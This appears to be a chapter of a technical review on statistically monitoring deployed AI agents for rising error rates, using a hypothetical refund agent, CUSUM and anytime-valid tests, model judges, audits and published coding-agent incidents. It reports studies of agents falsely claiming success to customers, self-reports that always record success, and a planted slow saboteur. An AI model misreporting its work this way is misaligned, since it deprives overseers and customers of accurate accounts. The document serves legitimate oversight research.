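Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and catch every slow saboteur. This conflict is milder for a monitor that tracks errors. A refund agent that learns a new returns policy should give different answers, but it shouldn't make more mistakes. Its error rate can rise for an innocent reason, such as harder requests, but customers still receive more wrong refunds. The shop should therefore change p0 only when someone decides a higher error rate is acceptable.

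### Guarantees on dependent data

*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often an ordinary test gives false alarms when it is repeated on a stream of scores from successive evaluation runs. The scores show whether a model acting as judge has drifted. A rolling test of recent averages, which the paper describes as the industry default, gave false alarms on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A calibrated test related to the CUSUM stayed within its false-alarm limit but missed a subtle change. An anytime-valid test stayed within its limit without calibration data and detected every change it had enough observations to find.

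Anytime-valid tests also rely on assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) tested one on forecasts of quantities such as weather, traffic and electricity use. The monitor bet on how each new forecast error would rank among the previous 250, and raised an alarm when one euro had grown to 20. The bets are fair if the order of the errors carries no information. In that case the guarantee allows false alarms in about 7 of 135 runs, but the monitor raised an alarm in all 135.

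To find out why, Han and Qu ran the same monitor on artificial independent scores, and it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. They then fed the complete forecasting system artificial data without drift, and all 60 runs raised alarms. The betting code was therefore sound, but the forecasting system's scores violated its assumption. One likely cause is that each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so neighbouring forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. The forecasting system also kept adjusting to its own errors, which links each error to the ones before it.

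Replacing the monitor with e-detectors didn't help. They raised alarms in all 135 runs at each of the thresholds 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The alarms at 1,000 are little evidence of a fault, because every stream had more than 12,900 steps and some false alarms were expected. At 10,000, one of the e-detectors raised a median of 320 alarms per run, when between 1.3 and 5.2 would be normal. At 100,000, a valid detector should have averaged at most about half a false alarm per run, even on the longest streams.

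These alarms also did damage, because each one made the forecasting system adapt more aggressively. On the weather data, this turned a brief spell of bad forecasts into a far worse one. With two of the three forecasting models, the errors grew so large that the researchers' safety limit ended all six runs. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response, and demotion at least doesn't make the agent worse.

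Forecast error measurements overlap by design, while each refund is a separate success or error, so the figure of 135 out of 135 is little guide to how often a refund chart would fail. The result does show that a monitor labelled anytime-valid can still fail when its data break its conditions. A shop could create the same overlap by testing the error rate over the latest 50 refunds after every refund, since neighbouring values would share 49 results. An agent that stores and reuses its past decisions could also make its later errors depend on earlier ones.

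### How clusters break the bet

When errors cluster, the bet favours the gambler straight after an error, and even mild clustering has a large effect. Suppose a sound refund agent still makes errors 2% of the time, but neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.10. The chance of an error is then 11.8% straight after an error and 1.8% after a success. On average, the next bet multiplies the gambler's pot by 0.996 after a success, which is almost fair, but by 0.118 × 3 + 0.882 × 0.959 = 1.20 after an error.

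The multipliers still average 1 over all tasks, so the game looks fair if you check only the overall error rate. But whenever the odds favour the gambler, the pot has just tripled. A pot that starts at one euro averages about three euros after a day of 100 refunds, even though the agent is sound, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of reaching €20.

Clusters can also last for whole days. A sound agent might make errors 1% of the time on four days out of five and 6% on the fifth, perhaps because of weekly promotions. It still averages 2%, but every fifth day it looks like a degraded agent, and the seven-error rule gives a false alarm about every 13 days instead of every 246.

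The simplest remedy is to set the threshold from the agent's results during a period when it was working well, kept in their original order. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) does something similar for classifiers that detect harmful prompts, using a monitor that compares the latest scores with an earlier reference set. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without any shift, took its highest value in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This method doesn't assume that results are independent, but the threshold applies only to streams of the same length and kind as those tested. When the traffic became as varied as it is in production, false alarms rose 5.4-fold until Leong recalibrated on similar traffic. With only 50 streams, the threshold also depends on the few most extreme ones.

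Mousavi and Reynolds tested another remedy, adjusted scoring, which gives an error less weight when it follows another error. The method needs a long, reliable record.

The shop can also count errors that share a cause as one incident, so eight refunds spoiled by one misread promotion would be recorded once. Incidents are closer to independent than individual errors are, but someone has to identify each cause before the chart is up to date. The chart also becomes less sensitive to a single cause that produces many errors, so the shop would need a separate limit on the size of an incident.

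Before relying on any of these, the shop can test its chart as Han and Qu tested theirs, by running it on the sound record in its original order and then on many shuffled copies. Shuffling breaks up any clusters of errors but keeps the total number the same. If the chart raises many more alarms on the original order than on a typical copy, the errors cluster or the error rate changed during the supposedly sound period, and someone has to read the cases to find out which.

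### What injected failures leave out

Researchers can measure detection delay with injected failures because they know the step at which each one starts, but injected failures tend to be easier to notice than natural ones. Dubey collected 30 runs without injecting failures, with the model set to produce more varied output than usual, and 11 failed. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed in material its sources didn't support. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Their AUROC for the natural failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing. Even after calibration on runs with the same setting, they raised alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program that checked for a final answer caught all seven runs that lacked one.

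Eleven failures are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and natural failures are slow to collect. Before a follow-up with 55 runs, Dubey decided to draw conclusions about detecting invented results only if at least ten appeared. Only two did, so the study made no claim.

Test sets also contain far more failures than a working agent produces. In AFTraj-2K, 41% of the runs failed. If a monitor catches 60% of failures and flags 5% of successful runs, 89% of its alarms on such a set are correct. At the refund agent's normal 2% error rate, only about 20% would be correct. A published precision figure therefore doesn't carry over to a shop's agent, although the detection and false-alarm rates might.

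The artificial changes across runs were also clearer than most real ones. Leong's shifted streams replaced harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, and Helm and colleagues planted a saboteur. None of these experiments followed an agent through thousands of ordinary tasks while its error rate rose from something like 2% to 6%, so they can't confirm the 160-task delay calculated for the refund chart or show how strongly a sound agent's errors cluster from week to week.

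## Recorded declines in deployed coding agents

Suppliers of coding agents have published accounts of declines in their agents' performance during ordinary use, including when each fault began and ended and how people noticed it. The accounts contain no task-by-task results, so nobody can run a control chart on them.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

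| Change | In force | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | 34 | The model thought less before acting |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | 15 | The agent forgot why it had taken earlier steps |
| Prompt limiting the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | 4 | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and announced the change in the product. It restored the old setting after users said they preferred the better results. An alarm on a customer's control chart in March would have been correct, even though Anthropic considered the change reasonable.

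The idle-session change was supposed to make Claude Code clear old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning on every later turn of that session. Human and automated code reviews, several layers of automated tests, and the staff's own use of the product all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers who tried to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find the cause.

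Several weeks of testing had shown no sign of harm from the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a wider range of tests. In one test, the length limit lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3% each, and Anthropic withdrew the line at once.

A three-point drop is hard to detect on a difficult test. Suppose an agent passes 58% of an evaluation's tasks with the old prompt and 55% with the new one. An ordinary comparison needs about 4,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. If the refund agent's error rate rose by three points, from 2% to 5%, a CUSUM with an ARL0 of 10,000 would catch it after about 240 refunds. The change is easier to detect when errors are rare because results vary much less from task to task.

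The refund shop handles 100 refunds a day. By the delay formulas given earlier, a chart tuned to a rise from 2% to 3% needs about 995 refunds, or about ten days, to detect it. The chart would probably catch a rise that small if it lasted 34 days, like the effort change, or 15 days, like the idle-session bug, but would probably miss one that lasted four days, like the length limit.

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but found them "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". At first, neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

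### Faults that reach only some requests

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on August 5, 2025, when its system started sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

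If a fault affects a share f of the tasks and raises their error rate from p0 to q, the overall rate rises by f × (q − p0). Because of this dilution, a fault that touches 0.8% of the traffic can raise the overall rate by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every affected request fails. The table applies the two shares to the refund agent. The delays are for a chart with an ARL0 of 10,000 that the shop has tuned to the exact size of the rise.

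| Share of refunds affected | Error rate among them | Overall error rate | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 6% | 2.03% | 8,700 tasks |
| 0.8% | 100% | 2.8% | 1,330 tasks |
| 16% | 6% | 2.6% | 1,660 tasks |
| 16% | 100% | 17.7% | 25 tasks |
| 100% | 6% | 6% | 160 tasks |

In the top row the chart is nearly useless, because a sound agent would trigger a false alarm after 10,000 tasks anyway. A large supplier has far more requests, but that helps less than it seems to, because its normal error rate probably moves by more than 0.03 points from day to day as users bring different work. A chart sensitive enough to detect the fault would also react to those movements.

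Anthropic gives other reasons why its evaluations missed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a fault can cause errors along the way without changing the final result. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. Two more faults began on August 25 and 26, with different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on August 29, but at first nobody connected them with a load balancing change that looked standard.

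The same fault can be heavily diluted in the supplier's records but concentrated in a single customer's, where the errors will also come in clusters. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore got many bad answers while most got none.

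### One chart or many

The usual way to deal with dilution is to keep a separate chart for each type of work. Suppose the shop's refunds fall into ten product categories of equal size, and a fault triples the error rate in one of them. The overall rate rises from 2% to 2.4%. A single chart for all refunds takes about 3,800 refunds to detect the change if it is tuned to detect a 6% rate, and about 2,700 if it is tuned to 2.4%. A chart for the affected category needs only 160 refunds in that category, which the shop reaches after 1,600 refunds overall, or 16 days.

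Ten such charts don't have to cause more false alarms than one, because each refund goes onto only one of them. If every chart has an ARL0 of 10,000 of its own refunds, the shop still sees one false alarm for every 10,000 refunds it handles. But ten charts are slower to detect a fault that affects all ten categories at once, because each holds only a tenth of the evidence. By a rough calculation, the first of them raises the alarm after 500 to 600 refunds, compared with 160 for a single chart. Keeping the overall chart as well avoids most of that delay, but it doubles the false alarms unless the shop raises the thresholds.

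Two common choices multiply the false alarms much further. One is setting the limit by the calendar. If each category's chart may give one false alarm every 100 days, the ten together give one every ten days. The other is using slices that overlap. If the shop charts its refunds by product, country, payment method and language, and also keeps the overall chart, each refund counts five times. The shop then gets an average of five false alarms per 10,000 refunds, although some will coincide. Raising the ARL0 of every chart to 50,000 brings this back to one per 10,000 refunds and adds about 60 tasks to each delay. These tasks must all come from the chart's own slice, so in a category with ten refunds a day they take six days.

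The larger problem is choosing slices that match the fault. A chart for each type of server would have exposed the routing fault, but customers can't see which server answers them. In the spring of 2026 the useful slice would have been sessions left idle for more than an hour, and hardly anyone would have thought of that beforehand. A developer of Claude Code, replying to a complaint in the thread *Issue*, read five of the user's transcripts and found that the agent had invented details on turns where it did no reasoning and had answered correctly on turns with deep reasoning. Turns without reasoning could also be charted separately, but someone had to read the transcripts to find that slice.

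The shop can at least record any fields it may later want to sort by, such as the version of the model and of each tool, the product, and how long the conversation had been idle. It can then run a few charts continuously and use the other fields to look for the source of the problem after an alarm. Searching dozens of slices will nearly always turn up one that looks bad by chance, so the shop should check any suspect slice against new refunds before blaming it.

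Anthropic's remedies after the 2026 faults include gradual rollouts, in which a change reaches a few users first. The supplier knows which users have the change and can compare them with the rest over the same days, so a busy season or a new kind of request affects both groups equally.

### Complaints as a signal

In both years users complained before Anthropic's own measurements showed a problem. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* describes a real fault behind such complaints, a software rollout that worsened some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025. He found the case notable because such complaints are often unfounded.

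In a Hacker News discussion carried by frontpage, an operator of a consumer product built on language models wrote that heavy users always believe the model is getting worse, even when every available statistic shows otherwise. Several times the operator announced an improvement that had not gone live, and users immediately praised the return of the performance they had missed. The operator also admitted to having sometimes degraded the product by accident, and said these faults went unnoticed for far too long because users' reports were so noisy.

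Users who are right that something changed can still be wrong about the cause. In April 2026, VentureBeat reported on a detailed public analysis by a user named Laurenzo, who cited a change that hides the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this change affected only the display. He pointed instead to two new default settings, one introduced on February 9 and the other the lower effort level, which VentureBeat dates to March 3 and Anthropic to March 4. For the shop, a rise in customer complaints is a reason to check more refunds, but the number of complaints is a poor error stream because it also depends on how many customers have recently heard that the agent is bad.

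### A daily test from outside

Marginlab, an independent tracker, avoids that problem by running Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, and recording how many the agent solves. The difficulty of the work stays roughly constant, and the benchmark supplies the labels.

In late January 2026, a Hacker News post drew attention to Marginlab's tracker, which showed a statistically significant drop of about four points over the past month. Commenters criticized the sample size, and one called the 14-point threshold for a significant one-day change meaningless. A co-creator of the original *SWE-bench* recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores. Marginlab's developers have described the daily intervals as too wide to be very useful and consider weekly totals more sensitive.

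*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the tracker's later thresholds as 13.8 points for a day's 50 runs, 4.8 points for 350 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400. Another commenter objected that the method seemed to account for random variation in the new score but not in the old one. If both scores come from 1,400 runs and lie near 56%, a difference must reach about 3.7 points to be significant, so a four-point drop would barely qualify. If the baseline had 350 runs, the threshold would be about 5.8 points, and the same drop would not be significant.

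Repeating the test every day also multiplies false alarms, as it did with the entrance exam. At the usual 5% level, an agent that never changes has a 79% chance of showing at least one "significant" change in 30 days. About half of these changes are apparent improvements, so there are fewer false alarms of a decline, but weekly and monthly tests add more. If the tracker recalculates its weekly total each day, neighbouring totals share six days of results, so a false alarm can repeat for most of a week and the repeats can look like confirmation.

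A single low day is also weak evidence of a decline. An agent that normally passes 58% of the tasks will pass 22 or fewer out of 50 about once a month. If its pass rate falls to 54%, it will do so about once every ten days. Such a day therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about three, by the same reasoning used earlier for single errors.

A CUSUM uses the daily results better, but it can't make up for the small sample. If it is set to give one false alarm a year, or one in 18,250 tasks, it needs about 975 tasks, or 20 days of the tracker's runs, to detect a fall from 58% to 54%. The SWE-bench co-author proposed a larger sample of at least 1,500 runs a day. With that sample, a chart with one false alarm a year would need about 2,000 runs, or a little over a day, at 30 times the daily cost.

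These figures come from treating each result as an independent draw. If the tracker uses the same 50 tasks every day, the scores vary less than independent draws would, because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. The real delay would then be shorter. But the tracker would never detect a fault that affects only other kinds of work.

Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied in the thread that a fault in the harness (the software around the model) had entered on January 26 and that the team had rolled it back on January 28. According to one commenter, the tracker's graph began on January 8, so it covered roughly 1,050 runs by the end of the month, and only about 100 of them fell within the fault. To lower the average by four points, the fault would have had to cause 42 extra failures among those 100 runs, cutting the pass rate from 58% to 16%.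 Another commenter saw only a small, fluctuating drop. Much of the apparent decline must therefore have come from something other than the fault, and chance is a good candidate.

Some commenters in the thread also suspected that the baseline was unusually high, because the graph began more than a month after the release of Opus 4.5, the model being tested. Others replied that Marginlab had no earlier data. If scores in the first weeks were high by chance, a steady agent would seem to decline as its scores returned to normal. Nobody can rule this out without a long record from before the suspected change.

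A benchmark also misses faults that its tasks don't trigger. Benchmark tasks normally start in a fresh session, and tasks that do so wouldn't have triggered the bug that affected Claude Code after a session had been idle for an hour. Similarly, a shop that tests its refund agent on 50 standard refunds every morning can detect a change in the model or a tool, but it still needs a chart of real refunds to catch faults that those tests miss.

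### Failures that look like successes

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied failures that nobody counted, unlike the errors discussed so far. Wu has continuously run a personal-assistant agent since March 2026, with about 40 scheduled jobs that collect information and send summaries to a person. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic check reported success. These failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days.

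The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, but Wu estimates that a person reading the agent's output found about 70% of the silent failures. Typically the reader noticed that a summary seemed shallow, or that the previous day's had never arrived. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test caught right away did not count as silent.

Four of the incidents involved invented content. In one, a malformed character in some collected text caused an error, and the error messages ended up in the data for a later step. The model at that step processed them as news and wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis out as a normal report, and an error stream would have recorded the task as a success.

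Other incidents produced no task to record. One new job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. For 13 hours, the agent's replies to its user contained only a code that another program deleted before delivery, so the user received nothing. A chart that updates once per task does not change when tasks stop arriving. The shop therefore needs a separate alarm for missing work, such as refund requests with no decision after a day.

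The checks can also fail. Wu discovered that 67 of them had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu found them by deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which didn't respond. On a chart designed to detect only rising errors, a broken check looks the same as excellent work. A sound refund agent gets through 300 refunds without an error only about once in 430 tries, so the shop should test its checks after three days with no recorded errors.

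Wu also reviewed whether the automatic audit could have predicted the first 15 incidents. It could not have fully prevented any of them, but with the checks Wu added afterward, it would have blocked at least half of each of 13 from recurring. Checks written after an incident are good at catching repeats of it, but new kinds of failure mostly require a person to look at the results, for which Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week.

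The study covers one system with an unusually attentive operator, so the 70% share could be much lower elsewhere. Wu and Claude, an AI assistant, classified the incidents without an independent check, and Claude also drafted the paper. Many of the incidents were faults in the surrounding software, including the longest, a backup that failed for 60 days. Not all of these faults would have raised the rate of wrong answers, which the refund chart measures.

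### Declines missing from the record

This section includes only declines that somebody eventually found. Wu acknowledges that the study omits failures still hidden when it ended, so the 60-day maximum covers only failures found by then. Suppliers' reports have the same selection bias, because a decline that looks like normal variation and then disappears after an unrelated update never gets a postmortem.

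The published dates also aren't enough to calculate how long a control chart would have taken to detect a fault, because the accounts leave out the error rate before the fault. Anthropic reports the share of requests that went to the wrong servers, but not how many of those requests got wrong answers or how many would have gotten wrong answers anyway. The 3% drop comes from one evaluation, and a customer can't use it to work out whether errors in its own work doubled or hardly changed. A shop needs its own records from before a supplier's fault began to measure how the fault affected its refunds.

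Even a dedicated search can miss a fault. After complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on October 31, 2025 that the Codex team had found no single large cause of a lasting decline, only shifts in behaviour and several smaller problems. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch) traces another fault to a release a month earlier, on October 1. johnzfitch reported it to OpenAI on January 8, 2026, 99 days after the release, with a cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements.

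## Studies of missing, late and wrong error labels

The detection delays in earlier sections apply when the shop knows, right after each refund, whether the agent got it right. In practice a label may be wrong, arrive weeks late or never arrive. Each of these problems makes the chart take longer to detect a rise in errors, and the shop can estimate the extra delay.

### Judges that mislabel refunds

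The cheapest way to label every refund is to have a second language model judge the agent's work. Dubey, who mainly studied monitoring within a run, also measured the accuracy of such a judge. On 161 prompts with known labels, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound runs. Dubey's earlier analysis had assumed rates of 90% and 2%.

If a judge catches a share d of the errors and wrongly flags a share f of the successes, a true error rate of p appears as

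p × d + (1 − p) × f.

With Dubey's figures, a sound refund agent appears to make errors 1.1% + 4.9% = 6.0% of the time, and a degraded one 3.3% + 4.7% = 8.0%, so a tripling of the true error rate looks like a rise of a third. The table gives the detection delay for several kinds of judge, calculated with the same formulas as before, an ARL0 of 10,000 and a chart tuned to the apparent rates.

| Errors caught | Successes wrongly flagged | Sound agent appears at | Degraded agent appears at | Average delay |
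|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 160 tasks |
| 90% | 2% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 280 tasks |
| 55% | 5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 790 tasks |
| 100% | 5% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 360 tasks |
| 55% | 0% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 250 tasks |

Wrong flags do more damage than missed errors because there are far more sound refunds than bad ones, so wrong flags outnumber real ones. The 790-task delay is a rough estimate because the 95% interval for the judge's catch rate runs from 44% to 65%, which corresponds to delays of about 640 to 1,060 tasks.

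These delays also assume that the shop has measured how often the judge flags a sound agent. If it feeds the judge's labels into a chart built to distinguish error rates of 2% and 6%, a sound agent looks exactly like a degraded one, and the chart raises a false alarm about every day and a half. Even after the shop corrects the baseline, the judge's rate of wrong flags has to stay the same. If that rate rises from 5% to 7%, perhaps because the supplier has updated the judge, a sound agent appears to have an 8% error rate, and the chart can't distinguish this from a real fault.

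A person can remove most of the wrong flags by checking only the refunds that the judge flags, about six a day while the agent is sound and eight after it has degraded. Confirmed errors then rise from 1.1% to 3.3% of refunds when the agent degrades (last row of the table), and the delay falls to 250 tasks. If the person instead checked six random refunds a day and the chart used only those, the delay would be about 1,100 tasks.

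But nobody looks at the errors the judge misses, and these may all be of one kind. Dubey's judge caught every run in which the agent drifted off its goal but only 18% of those in which corrupted content misled the agent. If a fault at the shop produced only errors of the second kind, the judge's flag rate would rise from 6.0% to 6.5%, and even a chart tuned to that rise would need about 3,400 tasks to detect it. The shop therefore needs some random checks as well.

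### Agents that report success

An agent can also tell a customer that it has paid a refund when it hasn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. The study used 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in which a program checks the final state of the database. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with a message claiming that the agent had done the job. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of all failures ended this way. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

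Model judges were poor at spotting these cases. Advani tried five judges with five prompts each, and the best combination reached an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is random guessing. Giving the judge the full task specification, which the agent never had, didn't help. The judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete regardless of the outcome, so they rated honest failures as worse than false successes.

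A much simpler detector, which scores a run by counting its words and short phrases with weights learned from labelled examples, did better than the best judge. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's flags were correct.

The two results aren't quite comparable, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test runs but nearly half of the judge's. When half the runs are false successes, flagging 10% of all runs can catch at most about a fifth of them. On the detector's mix of runs, the judge would have caught roughly 15% of false successes, so the difference in mix doesn't explain the whole gap.

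The detector's 72% probably overstates how well it would do on new tasks, though. That result is consistent with its AUROC of 0.94 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing. On new tasks the AUROC fell to 0.83, and a detector trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. Between 50 and 100 labelled examples of each kind, which a shop would have to collect first, brought one version back to around 0.8.

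For refunds, a database query works better than both methods. If the agent tells a customer that it has paid €40, a program can look for the payment. Advani also recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the account, only 3% of failures were false successes. That is 15 cases in a single domain, so something else about the tasks may explain the low rate. A database query can't show, however, whether the customer was entitled to the money.

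An agent's own status reports are a poor source of error labels. In Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents operate personal apps and record whether they succeeded. Two of the four agent designs recorded success every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so a control chart of their reports would stay flat even if their error rate rose.

Labels that the agent can influence are weak evidence about its error rate, because a change of model can lower the visible error rate even as the true rate rises. Suppose the shop's supplier replaces a model that hides 13% of its failures with one that hides 79%, and the true error rate rises from 2% to 6%. The visible error rate falls from 1.7% to 1.3%.

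### Work that nobody checks

While staff review each refund, their decisions also label the agent's work as right or wrong. Those labels stop once the agent pays refunds alone, so the shop has the least evidence about the agent's errors when staff no longer check its decisions. Many monitoring methods don't address this problem. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a betting monitor whose false-alarm limit holds under almost any change in the data, but the method requires the true answer after each decision.

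Their method multiplies the pot by 1 + λ(z − ε) after each task, where z is the loss on that task, ε is the highest acceptable average loss, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε at 2% and λ at about 2.04, an error triples the pot and a success shrinks it by 4%, as in the refund gambler's bets. But z can be any number from 0 to 1, so a shop that has labels could count a €5,000 mistake as 1 and a €5 mistake as 0.001.

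A random audit can replace the missing labels, but complaints can't, because customers who receive too much money rarely complain. After the agent has decided, the shop picks some refunds at random and has a person check them. The agent can't know which refunds the shop will pick, and every kind of refund has the same chance of selection. The shop then updates the chart only when an audited result comes in.

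The table below shows the delay when the shop allows one false alarm per 10,000 refunds, audited or not. At a 10% audit rate, that is one per 1,000 audited refunds. A degraded agent then triggers the alarm after about 81 audited refunds, or 810 refunds in all.

| Share of refunds audited | Average delay | Extra wrong refunds before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 160 refunds | 6 |
| 50% | 270 refunds | 11 |
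| 20% | 520 refunds | 21 |
| 10% | 810 refunds | 32 |
| 5% | 1,230 refunds | 49 |

Auditing a tenth as many refunds makes the delay five times as long, rather than ten, because fewer audited refunds pass between false alarms, so the alarm threshold can be lower. If the shop kept the original threshold, the delay would be 1,600 refunds, but a false alarm would come only once every 100,000 refunds.

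Auditing every refund instead of 10% would prevent about 26 wrong refunds per fault, or about €1,000 at the earlier figure of €40 each, but someone would have to check 90 more refunds a day. For most shops a 10% audit is the better choice. It also gives about the same delay as having Dubey's judge label every refund (790 tasks), and it can catch the kinds of error the judge misses.

The shop can audit more refunds while the chart is above zero and fewer once it drops back to zero. The false-alarm calculation per audited refund still holds, because the number of refunds the shop checks doesn't affect whether the next one is wrong.

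### Combining a few true labels with many predictions

A team with both an audit and a judge can use the audit to correct the judge. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this. It takes the error rate predicted by a model on the unchecked work and adds the average difference between true and predicted labels on the checked work.

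Suppose the judge flags 8% of 900 unaudited refunds. Among 100 audited ones, it flags seven, but the person finds only four errors. The judge overstated the error rate by three percentage points on the audited refunds, so the corrected estimate is 8% − 3% = 5%. If the audit is random, this estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, and a poor judge only makes it more variable.

To limit that variability, the method multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight η, which it learns from recent data. When η is zero, the estimate uses only the audit. For a judge as accurate as Dubey's and a 10% audit, the best weight is about 0.16 while the refund agent is sound and 0.34 after it degrades. Giving the judge full weight would more than triple the variance of the estimate for a sound agent, compared with ignoring the judge. The best weight instead reduces the variance by 8% to 17%,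 about as much as raising the audit rate from 10% to 11% or 12% would.

The shop could shorten the detection delay further by adding scores from the judge's labels to the audit's scores in a single chart. By the usual formulas, the delay would then be about 530 refunds instead of 810. But that calculation assumes the judge's accuracy stays fixed, an assumption Zhang and colleagues' correction doesn't need.

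The researchers' own experiments also show modest gains. In one, a small model answered questions from public test sets, and the monitor received one true label and 15 predicted labels at each step. From step 200, the researchers mixed in questions that the model couldn't answer, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and a monitor using only the true labels raised one at about step 530. The alarm came sooner when a better model predicted the labels, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest model. In a similar test on images, a method that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

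The monitor tests the average error rate since deployment, so, like any lifetime average, it can be slow to show a recent rise after a long good record. Putting the corrected estimates into a chart that resets would work better, and Zhang and colleagues cite other work that uses the same correction in tests for a change.

Prediction-powered methods need at least a few true labels, and some decisions have none. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) is about agents whose decisions are right only if they improve some average outcome that nobody observes directly. A person can look up whether a refund was correct, but if an agent redesigned the shop's refund page to reduce complaints, the shop would have only noisy before-and-after figures.

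For each decision, Cho and colleagues compute two e-values, one for the claim that the decision was right and one for the claim that it was wrong. An e-value averages at most one if its claim is false, so a large one is evidence for the claim. The method combines all the e-values into upper and lower bounds on the share of right decisions. The bounds remain valid if data collection stops at any time, and if later decisions depend on earlier results, as they do when an agent reacts to a false alarm.

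As a demonstration, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each propose up to 50 changes to speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. They timed each change on between 10 and 150 generated inputs and counted it as right if it saved at least 5% of the running time. The estimated lower bound on the share of right changes was about 15% for Opus, and the estimated upper bound for Haiku was 11%. Each model had one run, and the researchers call the demonstration a case study. The method assesses a finished series of decisions and doesn't detect when an agent has become worse, so it is more useful for deciding whether to grant autonomy than for a running chart.

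### Labels that arrive weeks late

Customers often dispute a card payment only after days or weeks, and users report a bug only once they run into it. If the shop relied on complete labels that arrived 30 days after each refund, the chart would need the usual 160 refunds to detect the rise, plus the 3,000 refunds made during the 30-day delay. The agent would make about 126 extra wrong refunds in that time, four times as many as with the 10% audit.

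A shop can partly reduce the delay by tracking an outcome it learns sooner, such as whether a refund is disputed within seven days. If half of the errors surface by then, the apparent error rate rises from 1% to 3% when the agent degrades. The chart needs about 270 refunds to detect this rise, so with the week's wait the alarm comes after about 970 refunds. Each refund must enter the chart only when it is exactly seven days old, because counting newer refunds as successes before anyone has complained would always make recent work look better than it was.

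This remedy depends on customers taking as long to complain as they did before. If a new button makes complaining easier, customers will report more errors within the week, and the chart will show the agent getting worse even if its error rate has not changed.

Another approach monitors signals that are available immediately and might change with the error rate. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on 590,540 online card payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The study trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then monitored five later periods for changes in the payments' features, the model's scores and its confidence. The monitor detected a change in all five periods when Solozobov added noise to three features, but in none when only the link between features and fraud changed.

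The second result is the important one, although it was certain in advance because the monitor received exactly the same inputs as in the run without any change. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 and the agent keeps applying the old rule, the same requests come in and the agent makes the same decisions with the same confidence. More of those decisions are wrong, but no proxy changes.

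Proxies can also react to harmless changes. In the first period of the noise test, the monitor detected a change although the fraud model was about as accurate as it would have been without the noise (0.179 versus 0.178 on a measure of accuracy). When a proxy changes, it is therefore better to audit more refunds for a while than to demote the agent.

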